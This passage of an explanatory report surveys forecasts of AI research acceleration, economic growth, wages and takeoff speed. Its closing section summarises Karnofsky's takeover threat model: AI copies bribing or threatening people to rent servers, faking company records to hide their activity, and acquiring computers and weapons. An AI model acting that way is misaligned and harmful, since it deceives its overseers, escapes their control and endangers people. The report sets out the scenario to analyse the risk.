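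The capability estimate is probably too high. It uses the 50% time horizon and assumes that horizons at higher success rates grow as quickly. But the earlier rough estimates for OpenAI's research tasks show almost no growth in the 80% horizon. If research requires reliable agents, AI will take over research tasks more slowly than Tadepalli's model predicts.

The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which makes an explosion look easier. It treats AI surpassing the best people at a task only as a gain in efficiency, which could make an explosion look harder. For example, an AI far better than any person at choosing which ideas to test might speed up research in ways the model doesn't capture.

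### Is the loop already strong enough?

Measurements of how much AI speeds up its own development are still crude. A 2025 trial by Becker and colleagues found that AI tools made experienced programmers less productive. By 2026, technical workers surveyed by METR thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about 4 times as productive. Anthropic also reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The trend is clearly upward, but most of these figures measure people's impressions or the amount of code they produce, which don't show how much faster the models are improving.

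Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use such figures to test whether the loop could sustain itself without more people or chips. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × extra research effort per unit of AI ability × AI ability gained from better algorithms > 1

They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Judging from past models, tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so that tripling the effort triples the efficiency. For the loop to sustain itself, those 7 points must therefore triple research effort again, which requires each point to raise it by about 15%.

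Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has actually raised research effort by about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. If staff have since become 4 times as productive, the gain averages about 9% per point. Seven points would then raise research effort by only about 80%, so each round of improvement would be smaller than the last. They conclude that the loop is probably not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but is getting stronger.

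The 9% could easily be too high. They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Even a fourfold gain in engineering would raise research output by less than that, because research also depends on computing.

The 9% estimate could also be too low for the newest models, because it averages over the whole period. If the first 8 points added nothing and the last 8 produced the entire fourfold gain, each of the later points would be worth about 19%, which is above the threshold. This split is only an illustration, but it shows that an average of 9% doesn't rule out a stronger loop today.

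The threshold is also uncertain. They assume that better algorithms triple efficiency each year, but they also cite an estimate of tenfold when all stages of training are included. Using that estimate and changing nothing else would lower the threshold to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough. The threshold would rise if research effort has been growing faster than they assume, which OpenAI's increased use of agents makes plausible.

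The more recent claim by Anthropic staff that the company's best internal model makes them 12 times as productive is also inconclusive. Meeting the 15% threshold over 16 points would take roughly a tenfold gain, but the internal model is presumably well ahead of Opus 4.8. If it were 24 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it would need to make research at least 25 times as productive.

### A short burst or a lasting acceleration

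AI may speed up some parts of research much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people who have between 8 and 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but that the models often fail at complex debugging. Progress could therefore come in bursts, each lasting until AI has made most of the improvements it is good at finding.

One such task is rewriting the low-level code that performs a model's arithmetic on a chip. If that code already uses half of the chip's capacity, even a perfect version can only double the speed. Amdahl's law applies here too, because the stages of training that AI hasn't sped up eventually take most of the time.

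AI is getting better at choosing what research to do, as well as at doing it. Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of its own researchers, and Mythos Preview's were better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. If this continues, AI could find new directions when the old ones run out, and the bursts could merge into a longer acceleration. But choosing well among options that researchers have already identified is different from coming up with new ideas.

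Faster progress in AI research also might not carry over to other work. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely at first in fields such as software and mathematics than in work that is hard to check. AI research could speed up greatly while agents improved only slightly at running a hospital or negotiating a contract.

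## What would millions of AI workers do to the economy?

If agents could run hospitals and negotiate contracts as well as they write code, the size of the AI workforce would matter to the whole economy. Some forecasters expect explosive growth, which usually means output rising by 20% or more a year, compared with about 3% for the world today. Epoch AI sets out the core of the argument, which is that the supply of labour limits growth, and the number of AI chips can double in a year, much faster than the human population can. If AI could fully replace human workers, the workforce could grow many times faster than it does now, and so could output.

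A simple production function shows how this would work:

Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

Y is output, A is the level of technology, K is capital such as buildings and machines, and L is labour. The exponents reflect workers' share of all income, which is about two-thirds. An AI that could do any job would count as part of L. Seven million of them, Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI in 2025, would add 0.2% to the world's 3.5 billion workers and about 0.13% to output. With 3.5 billion of them, L would double and output would rise by 59%, even if K stayed the same.

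These workers would soon run short of things to work with, so the argument also relies on them to build more capital. If machines can do all the work, including making other machines, then

growth = share of output reinvested × yearly output per dollar of capital − depreciation

At present, the world might reinvest about 20% of its output, get 40 cents of output a year from each dollar of capital, and lose 5% of its capital to wear each year, which gives growth of 3% a year. Investing more brings smaller and smaller gains, because the same number of people have to operate more machines. That limit disappears if the machines need no operators. If cheap AI labour raised yearly output to one dollar for each dollar of capital, and owners reinvested 40% of that output, the economy would grow by 35% a year.

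AI workers could also do research, which raises A. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computing can do all production and scientific work. In the long run, output grows 1 + 1/β times as fast as computing, where β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 3, output grows a third faster than computing. Restrepo concludes that growth need not explode, but he assumes that computing grows at a fixed rate. That rate might rise if a richer economy could buy more chips and AI researchers could design better ones.

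### The tasks that AI can't do

The argument changes a great deal if AI replaces people at only some tasks. The economist Charles Jones calls the remaining tasks weak links, because a chain is only as strong as its weakest one. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what would happen if AI could do some tasks in unlimited quantities while everything else stayed the same. Output would be multiplied by

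(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here s is the share of the economy's spending that goes to those tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, this time between tasks. Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3, which means doing more of one task is a poor substitute for doing another.

| What AI can do without limit | Share of the economy | Output if σ = 0.3 | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
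| Software | 2% | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| All cognitive work | 33% | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Everything except 5% of tasks | 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3, an AI that did 95% of all tasks for free would make the world 3.6 times as rich. If that gain took 20 years, growth would average 6.6% a year. Growth would then fall to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5%, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year.

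These figures are probably too low, because the formula leaves the displaced workers idle. If everyone who did cognitive work could move to the remaining human jobs and do them equally well, output would rise by about 48% instead of 19%, with a σ of 0.3. That would still be a one-off gain, and the assumption is unrealistic because few accountants, for example, would be equally good as electricians.

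History gives the weak-link argument some support. When one industry becomes much more productive, its prices fall and people spend a growing share of their income on whatever is still slow to produce. Economists call this the Baumol effect, or cost disease. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* notes that farming once made up 90% of the economy and now makes up 0.8%, while healthcare, education and housing hold back total output. Similarly, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that computing still accounts for less than 5% of American output, although a phone has about 100 million times as many transistors as the devices of the early 1970s.

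### Would anyone automate the rest?

Scarce tasks are expensive, which gives companies a reason to automate them. If a care worker costs $30 an hour and a robot that does the same work costs $90, a nursing home will employ the person. If growth elsewhere raises the worker's wage to $100, the nursing home will buy the robot. Jones and Tonetti include this effect in their model, so they do not assume that people will always do the tasks they do today. They disagree with more optimistic forecasters mainly about how long the last tasks will take to automate.

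Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post replying to Jones, predicts that by about 2030 robots will be able to do general labour as well as a typical person. Jones suggests that people may still do some work for decades, such as rewiring an old building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outdo people at any of these tasks that growth requires. If so, σ would matter much less, because the remaining weak links would be things like energy, which machines can help to expand.

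The reply is right about what would follow from capable robots, but it offers weak evidence that they will arrive so soon. It extends METR's trend, which comes from software tasks, to physical work, and it treats the remaining problems in robotics as ordinary engineering. Agents still do much worse on messy office tasks than on METR's tests, and physical work in places like old buildings is messier still.

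Cost may also keep employers from automating tasks they have little of. Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Scale*, point out that training or adapting a model for a task has a fixed cost, so automation pays only if there is enough of the task to do. If adapting a model costs $1 million and saves $10 an hour, an employer needs 100,000 hours of the work, or about 50 years of one person's time, to break even. A large hospital chain might have that much of a task, but a village clinic wouldn't. An AI that could learn any job from a short explanation would remove most of this cost. This is another reason the ability to learn on the job matters so much to these forecasts.

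### What a large workforce can't hurry

Physical work needs steel, land and electricity as well as labour, and AI agents cannot pour concrete, however many there are. Even if robots could, the economy would first need more robots, mines and power stations. Building these faster would cost more, because suppliers charge more and waste more when everyone expands at once.

Amodei raised the same issue in *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he asked what a task needs besides intelligence. He listed the slow pace of cells and machines, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, human laws and habits, and the limits set by physics. Particle physicists, for example, can't reason their way to data that only a larger accelerator could produce. He expects AI to find ways around most of these obstacles in time, though not around the laws of physics. It might, for instance, develop laboratory tests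 that replace some animal trials.

Getting permission can take time even in an emergency. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that the American regulator's advisers met to consider the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. A million more vaccine designers would not have brought that meeting forward. One possible reason for the delay was a rule that such meetings need at least 15 days' notice.

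Companies also take time to adopt a tool that already works. Amodei told Patel that large firms have to clear Anthropic's coding agent with their lawyers and security staff before thousands of people can use it, so they start months later than small companies. He expects AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, but not instantly. For comparison, the first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as the main source of power in American industry until about 1920, according to Inference Magazine.

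Patel was not convinced. He said AI should be easier to take on than a person, because a new AI worker can read a company's files in minutes and an employer can copy one that has already proved itself. Yet employers still pay people more than $50 trillion a year in wages. He suspects people often blame slow adoption when the model can't do the job. The low success rates on real work described earlier support his view of current agents. If future agents can do the work, the delays Amodei describes will matter more, but they seem more likely to last months or years than the four decades electricity took.

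### What the models forecast

The economist Daron Acemoglu made the lowest well-known estimate in 2024. He reasoned that companies would find it profitable to automate only about 5% of tasks with AI within ten years. Jones and Tonetti report his result as less than 0.1 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data choices and arrived at 0.7 points. Both estimates treat AI as a tool for existing businesses, so they are of little use for predicting the effects of an AI that could replace people entirely.

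Jones and Tonetti (2026) find that, within a given task, machines in the US have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers since 1950. Automation therefore raises economic growth mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines. If automation continues as it has in the past, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines in every industry improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. In that scenario, the model predicts infinite income before 2060 unless people must always do some of the work. Infinite income is impossible, so the model must stop being accurate before that point.

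The historical data behind these results are shaky. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks each industry had automated and when, a step they call "heroic", and they describe their numbers as preliminary. By May, Jones's slides showed growth of 13% in 2040 for the faster case.

*GATE* (2025), a model built by Epoch AI, lets users set assumptions about how much computing it would take to automate every task, how well AI output makes up for missing human work, and how costly it is to expand quickly. It then calculates how much a society should invest in AI to get the most value from future consumption, and how output changes as a result. The model leaves out AI's effect on research in fields other than computing, which could make its growth forecasts too low. It also ignores shortages of training data, which could make it predict automation too early. It assumes a single planner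 makes investment decisions for everyone, while real companies compete and may hold products back.

| Forecast | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Companies automate about 5% of tasks in ten years | Less than 0.1 points added to yearly productivity growth |
| Aghion and Bunel | Acemoglu's approach with different data | 0.7 points added |
| Inference Magazine | People manage teams of agents | 3 to 9 points added to yearly growth, probably near the low end |
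| Jones and Tonetti | Automation continues as in the past | 2.5% growth in 2075 |
| Jones | Every industry improves as computing has | 13% growth in 2040 |
| Bayesian Investor | Robots match a typical worker by about 2030 | At least 30% growth by 2040 |

The forecasts differ mainly over how many kinds of work AI will do, and by when. The number of AI copies matters much less. Doubling the AI workforce would barely change Acemoglu's estimate, because the extra workers would have no new kinds of work to do.

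### Why wages might rise and then fall

Automation pushes pay up by making the tasks that still need people more valuable, and down by leaving more people competing to do them. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models the balance between these effects. In the model, people can do every task, while machines can do only those that companies have learned to automate.

The table shows a simple case in which machines can do five times as much work as all the people in the economy, and σ is 0.5. Output and wages both start at 1.

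| Share of tasks that machines can do | Output | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 30% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 96% |
| 60% | 4.3 | 3.0 | 69% |
| 80% | 6.0 | 1.4 | 24% |
| 83% or more | 6.0 | 1.0 | 17% |

At first, machines produce plenty of the automated goods and human work is scarce, so wages triple. Later, workers crowd into the few remaining tasks and their pay falls. When 83% of tasks are automated, there are so many workers for each remaining task that an extra person adds no more to output than an extra machine. Wages therefore collapse while people still do a sixth of all tasks.

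More machines can delay the fall in wages. If the economy had ten times as many by the time they could do 83% of tasks, the wage would be 16 instead of 1, because human work would be scarce again. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. The faster automation goes, the more likely wages are to fall. In the scenarios where machines can do every task within 5 or 20 years, the economy grows about ten times as fast as usual, but wages collapse before all tasks are automated. Korinek (2024) adds in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* that labour and computing then earn equal returns.

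In Restrepo's account, the wage from then on is set by the value of the computing needed to do the same work. If the computing needed for an hour of someone's work could otherwise produce $5 of output, no employer will pay that person more than $5 for the hour. The wage stays above zero because hiring the person frees those chips for other work, but it stops rising with the economy. If workers began with half of all income and their wages stayed flat while output grew by 10% a year, their share would be about 3% after 30 years. Nearly all the rest would go to the owners of computing. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) also find that explosive growth can leave long-run wages stagnant, using a model in which automation depends on accumulating data.

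Restrepo nevertheless argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AI, since they could always form a separate economy without it. But his baseline is an economy in which computers do no work, and the final wage in the table also equals the wage before any automation. Someone who already earns three times that wage would lose two-thirds of their pay. The argument also assumes that labour and computing are the only scarce inputs. A separate economy would have to compete with data centres and robot factories for land and energy, and Korinek and Suh find that fixed resources like these can make wages fall further.

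Some jobs might survive because people want a person to do them. Restrepo suggests hospitality and live performance, and Korinek and Suh suggest priests and judges. Pay in such jobs could keep rising if society reserved enough work for people, but Restrepo expects it to stay below the cost of the computing that could do the same work.

The cost of the first human-level AI would affect how suddenly these changes came. If it needed so much computing that an hour of its work cost $1,000, employers would automate the best-paid work first and the rest as prices fell, so pay would change gradually. If it were cheap from the start, workers' labor could lose most of its market value in the year that AI learned their last remaining task.

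### Jobs so far

Radiology shows why automating part of a job can help the people who do it. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Jones points out that there are now more radiologists, with higher pay, because they do much more than read scans. He expects the opposite for Uber drivers, since a self-driving car takes over the whole job.

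Studies of young workers conflict. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used American payroll records to study people aged 22 to 25. In the occupations most exposed to AI, their employment had fallen 13% relative to less exposed work, while older people in the same occupations had kept their jobs. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, matched surveys of Danish workers to official records and found that chatbots had no measurable effect on earnings or hours in any of 11 occupations.

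Both studies could be right, because a company that stops hiring beginners doesn't have to cut the pay or hours of its existing staff, and a beginner's job often contains more of the routine work that AI does well. But rising interest rates and earlier overhiring at technology companies also reduced openings for young programmers, and payroll records can't fully separate those causes from AI. Both studies mostly measure the effect of chatbots, because their data end before companies began to use agents widely.

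## How quickly could the change come?

A slow transition would give workers, companies and governments years to adjust, while a fast one might give them months. Forecasters use *takeoff* to mean the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, and *takeoff speed* to mean the length of that period.

Takeoff speed is separate from the date when human-level AI arrives. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2028 and vastly superhuman AI in 2040 predicts an earlier arrival but a slower takeoff than someone who expects them in 2045 and 2046.

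Forecasters also choose different start and end points. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi lists several things people may mean by "timelines", such as the time until an AI has a certain ability, until it affects the physical world, or until human decisions can no longer change the outcome. These events could be years apart.

### Many copies at once, or a few expensive ones

Suppose OpenAI discovered a software improvement that let its existing models do any remote job without using more computing power. On the earlier estimate, its chips could already support about 13 million AI workers at GPT-5's rate of token use, so it would have that many capable workers as soon as it installed the improvement. Forecasters call this a *compute overhang*, because the chips for a huge AI workforce exist before the AI does.

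The argument assumes that the missing ability comes from a better method rather than bigger computers, and that the new system costs about as much to run as the old one. The developer would start copies on its training cluster, move chips from its older models within days, and rent more over the following months. Millions of copies could be running within weeks, though finding useful work for them all would take longer.

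The later human-level AI arrives, the larger the overhang would be. At Dean's growth rate of 2.25 times a year, a method discovered five years later would have 58 times as much computing available. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a post by the group behind AI 2027, Kokotajlo suspects that a late takeoff would be extremely fast for this reason. He adds that the first methods to work would probably waste much of their computing, leaving room for large efficiency gains. In the group's model, however, early arrivals tend to go with fast takeoffs, though he is not sure the model is right.

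An overhang requires only that chip owners would earn more from human-level AI than from whatever their chips do now, so it can exist even though idle chips are scarce in 2026. Outsiders might get little warning, because AI would lack the ability until someone found the method. The best early sign would be agents that fall just short of doing a job but cost far less than the person who does it. Redwood Research's results on software tasks, where AI cost about 3% as much as a person, already look like this.

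The first human-level system might instead need so much computing that only 1,000 copies could run. Their number would then grow with the supply of chips and the efficiency of software. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, 1,000 copies would become a million in three years. If it grows fourfold a year, that would take five years.

Companies would use the first copies for work worth far more than a salary, such as designing chips or drugs, and everyone else would wait for the price to fall. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the cost of a given AI task falls fourfold a year, a task that needs $1 billion of computing today would need about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

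In this scenario, the early signs would be impressive demonstrations that few customers could afford to repeat. Some have already happened. Genewein and colleagues mention AI runs that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and that found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system and drafted fixes for them. But the price might soon fall if the developer put its 1,000 copies to work on making themselves cheaper to run.

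### One task after another

AI may reach human level at different times in different kinds of work, rather than all at once. OpenAI's agents, for example, are already much better at monitoring training runs than at writing the code that serves models. If this unevenness continues, 10 million instances might count as 10 million human-level translators but no human-level site managers, so the number of human-level workers would depend on the kind of work.

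Genewein and colleagues think the future may be better described as a series of large changes than as one step. They argue that much of the change would come even if the best models stopped improving, because falling costs would turn the work that AI can already do into a commodity that customers could buy from interchangeable suppliers. They call this *cognitive industrialization*, by analogy with what machines did to manual work.

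This scenario could take from a few years to several decades. Early on, prices and hiring would change in some occupations but not in neighbouring ones. The evidence so far on young programmers and Danish office workers roughly fits this pattern, but a technology with modest effects would also produce it.

### Davidson's model of 2023

Gradual progress can still be quick. In a 2023 report, Tom Davidson defined takeoff as the time between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, he estimated that this would take about three years and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

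His model begins with the computing needed to train an AI that can do everything, which he inferred from the human brain. It then assumes that a smaller amount is enough for an AI that can do 20%. As effective compute grows from the smaller amount to the larger, AI takes over more of the research on software and chips, and that research makes effective compute grow faster. In simplified form,

length of takeoff = log(gap in effective compute) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute)

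If doing all jobs takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as doing 20% of them, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, takeoff lasts four years. With 25-fold growth it lasts 2.9 years. If the gap is only a factor of 100, tenfold growth closes it in two years.

The total computing requirement mostly affects when takeoff begins. With growth of tenfold a year, making both thresholds 100 times higher would delay takeoff by two years but wouldn't change how long it lasts. With Davidson's own settings, the model predicted human-level AI in 2040. AI Futures Project reports that computing and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and that the updated model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

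The gap is the weakest part of the calculation. When Davidson wrote, nobody had seen an AI that could do 20% of the economy's work, and there is still no agreed way to tell whether one exists. His definition is also about what AI *can* do, so an economy might reach his endpoint while people still do most of the jobs.

### AI research first

AI developers want to automate their own research before most other work. They know this work well, can score many of its results by computer, and don't need another company's permission to automate it. If they succeed, AI could be doing nearly all AI research while hospitals and law firms still use it mainly for paperwork. Better AI would then follow quickly and spread to the rest of the economy.

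AI 2027 described this sequence in 2025. Its *Takeoff Forecast* began with a "superhuman coder", an AI system that a company could use to run 30 agents for each of its human researchers, with 5% of its computing power. A company with 1,000 researchers could run 30,000 agents. Each would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best programmer. The milestone requires ability, number and speed, so a brilliant system that needed too much computing power to run in those numbers would not count.

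The AI Futures Project's current model uses milestones that mostly describe ability:

- An *automated coder* can replace all of a company's programmers.
- A *superhuman AI researcher* can replace all of its researchers, because it matches the best of them at choosing experiments and learning from the results. The group calls this skill research taste.
- *Top-expert-dominating AI* is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all mental work.
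- *Superintelligence* is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional.

The model originally estimated the date of the automated coder by extending the trend in METR's time horizons. But nobody knows how long a time horizon an AI needs before it can replace a programming staff. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore added methods that use AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up their programmers.

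Once AI has automated coding, the speed of the change depends mainly on research taste. Faster coding helps less and less, because it can't speed up a company that has run out of chips for experiments, while better taste lets the company learn more from each experiment. Progress accelerates if taste improves faster than good ideas become harder to find.

In December 2025 simulations using the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the model's builders, each doubling of research speed took 20% longer than the last in the median case, assuming that only taste improved. In 38% of simulations, each doubling was shorter than the last. If the first doubling took three months, five doublings would take 22 months in the median case, or about eight months under AI 2027's assumption that each takes 30% less time than the one before. More chips would shorten both times.

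The full model's results therefore ranged from a takeoff lasting months to one that stalled until the company had more computing power. Lifland adjusted the output by judgement and gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within one year and a 60% chance within three. The group acknowledges that many of the model's inputs are guesses, so these odds are best read as informed opinion.

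### What an 18-month takeoff would look like

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives 1.5 years as the time from an automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI if nobody slows development. The group offers the figure "for the sake of example", as a conclusion independent assessors might reach, and stresses that takeoff speed is highly uncertain. The figure is consistent with Lifland's odds but did not come from the model.

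Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, treats the 1.5 years as an estimate and builds a simple model of what happens during them. Ability runs from 0 at the automated coder to 1 at the end, and it grows according to

pace of progress = research speed at the current ability × (computing used for research)^ε

In Gan's scenario, computing doubles every six months, and an AI at the end of the period does research ten times as fast as one at the start with the same computing. Gan's example value for ε is ½, so four times as much computing doubles the pace. The table uses that value and removes each source of acceleration in turn, without changing the starting pace.

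| What speeds up research | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Better AI and more computing | 18 months |
| Better AI only | 32 months |
| More computing only | 30 months |
| Neither | 81 months |

The two sources matter about equally here, so a chip shortage could delay the end by more than a year even if AI systems were excellent researchers. Gan chose the starting pace to get a result of 18 months, so the model cannot show whether that length is right.

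Progress in the early months could be misleading. With both sources at work, AI would cover only 18% of the distance in the first nine months, and half of it in the last three months. Someone who extended the early progress in a straight line would expect the full distance to take more than four years.

People outside the company might notice even later. The Indian Express reports that the models behind Anthropic's recent acceleration were still unreleased when METR examined them. The clearest early sign of this scenario is therefore that a developer's models improve faster than its growth in computing power can explain, and outsiders need access to the developer's records to see it.

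### Decades of adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society much as earlier technologies did. Genewein and colleagues describe this future as one where AI's effects are profound but no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and arrive slowly enough for societies to adapt without great disruption.

On this view, the pace depends mainly on how quickly organisations redesign jobs, regulators approve new uses, and people learn what to trust, rather than on what AI systems can do. If AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, it could take decades to reach most of the economy. Early signs of a slow transition would be AI systems' test scores rising while adoption stays slow and profits change little.

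Malcolm Murray, an expert in managing AI risks, similarly said in early 2026 that the "enormous inertia of the real world" would delay complete social change, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, which relays a Guardian report. He also said many people had moved their forecasts later as they realised how uneven AI's performance was.

The surveys of adoption described earlier support this view for most of the economy. They are much less relevant to a company that automates its own research, because it can put its agents to work without a regulator's approval or new customers. Slow adoption elsewhere would still limit the revenue that pays for chips. But even if ordinary firms took 30 years to reorganise, the AI available to them could become superhuman in the first few years.

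### Why the forecasts moved in November 2026

On 5 November, METR reported that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If so, AI accounts for 0.7 of the extra 0.9, making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

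Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even their most aggressive forecast in August gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They calculate that the speed-up puts AI's contribution five months ahead of AI 2027's schedule. They also stress that speeding up all progress by 1.7 times is much harder than making each employee 1.7 times as productive.

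They now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They reached this view partly by extending several trends:

- The recent improvement in research taste gives July or September 2027.
- The share of Anthropic's research that AI has taken over gives late 2027.
- Employees' own estimates of their productivity give mid-2028.
- The AI Futures Model gives a median of February 2027 if they keep only the simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up.

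Most of these methods use evidence from Anthropic, and two depend directly on METR's estimate, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. METR would not be surprised if progress had sped up by anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If AI caused 80% of that speedup too, its contribution could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.6 times. At the low end, AI's effect would be about the same as the figure Lifland and colleagues consider for May, so most of the surprise would disappear.

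The measure also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real gain, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Infobae reports that METR found no major obstacle that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in this finding. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as saying that METR had concluded AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

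The group's forecasts have moved a lot before. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first months of 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which would delay its takeoff from late 2027 to mid-2029. They later raised the figure to about 75%. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher was about 2030 until METR's report and is now 2027. It is reasonable to change a forecast in response to strong evidence, but a forecast that a single report can move by three years is fragile.

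### Forecasts of different things

Other forecasters give later dates, partly because they forecast different events. In December 2025, a combined forecast from the prediction websites Metaculus and Manifold put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50%, according to AI Futures Project.

The wording of a question can change such dates by decades. AI Futures Project notes that in a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, but the median date for all occupations becoming fully automatable was 2116. These answers are hard to reconcile, because a machine that is better at every task could do every occupation. Many respondents had probably not thought about the question for long. The table lists forecasts made after METR's report.

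| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI can replace all of a company's AI researchers | Probably in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI matches or beats top experts at virtually all mental work | 35% to 65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| thezvi | AI can replace all of a company's AI researchers | Somewhat below 50% in 2027 | None stated |

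Progress could also slow down. As described earlier, Toby Ord argues that further gains from reinforcement learning would take enormous amounts of training. In December 2025, Kokotajlo also argued that developers, who had rapidly increased their spending on reinforcement learning since 2024, could not keep doing so at the same rate once it used most of their training compute. Anthropic's results since then count against an early slowdown, though a year of faster progress does not rule out a later one.

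The November evidence makes it a serious possibility that AI research will be automated within two years, and thezvi's odds seem more defensible than a firm prediction for 2027. It is weak evidence of when AI will do most jobs, because METR measured how models at one company improved, not how well they do ordinary work.

### The scenarios side by side

The scenarios can overlap. AI could take over research first, run on an overhang of existing chips, and still take decades to change hospitals. Events in 2026 look most like task-by-task automation across the economy, with AI research ahead of other work. The durations in the table start from different points, so a shorter one does not always mean an earlier date.

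| Scenario | Main assumption | What grows, and how fast | Early signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute overhang | A new method makes existing chips able to run human-level AI cheaply | The number of copies, from none to millions within weeks or months | Agents that are nearly good enough and cost far less than staff |
| Expensive first systems | Human-level AI needs enormous computing at first | The number of copies, from 1,000 to a million in three to five years | Striking demonstrations that few customers can afford |
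| Task by task | AI's abilities stay uneven | The range of work AI can do, from 20% to all of it in about three years (Davidson) or much longer | Some occupations change while similar ones don't |
| AI research first | Research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find | The ability of each copy, from automated coder to superintelligence within three years (60% chance, Lifland in 2025) | Models improve faster than growth in computing explains |
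| Decades of adoption | Organisations and rules change slowly | The use of AI, over several decades | Test scores rise while adoption and profits barely move |

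## What would a fast change mean for safety and government?

In the faster scenarios, a few companies would be running millions of capable agents before anyone had much practice at overseeing them. The agents might overpower people, or help a small group overpower everyone else. They might also become too numerous for humans to supervise, and change the world faster than governments can respond. By December 2026, worries like these had led the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to propose limits on AI progress.

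### Could human-level AIs defeat humanity?

In a 2022 post on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argued that AI systems might be able to take over the world through numbers alone, without being far cleverer than people, as they are in most stories of AI takeover. The several hundred million copies in his scenario would outnumber the American armed forces, including reserves, by more than 100 to one. He compared them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who were trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

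Karnofsky expects companies to create this population because it would be profitable. The AIs would mostly behave well while their numbers and responsibilities grew. People could still shut down the few places that hold most of the servers, so the AIs would first need computers that nobody would switch off. They might bribe or threaten people into renting servers for them, or fake a company's records to make it look as if the AIs were doing their normal work. They could then earn money, buy more computers and develop weapons.

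He asks readers to assume that the AIs would coordinate against humanity "for some weird reason", and saves the explanation for later posts. His conclusion therefore depends on the AIs sharing a hostile aim, being able to act together, and getting computers and equipment that people could not take back.

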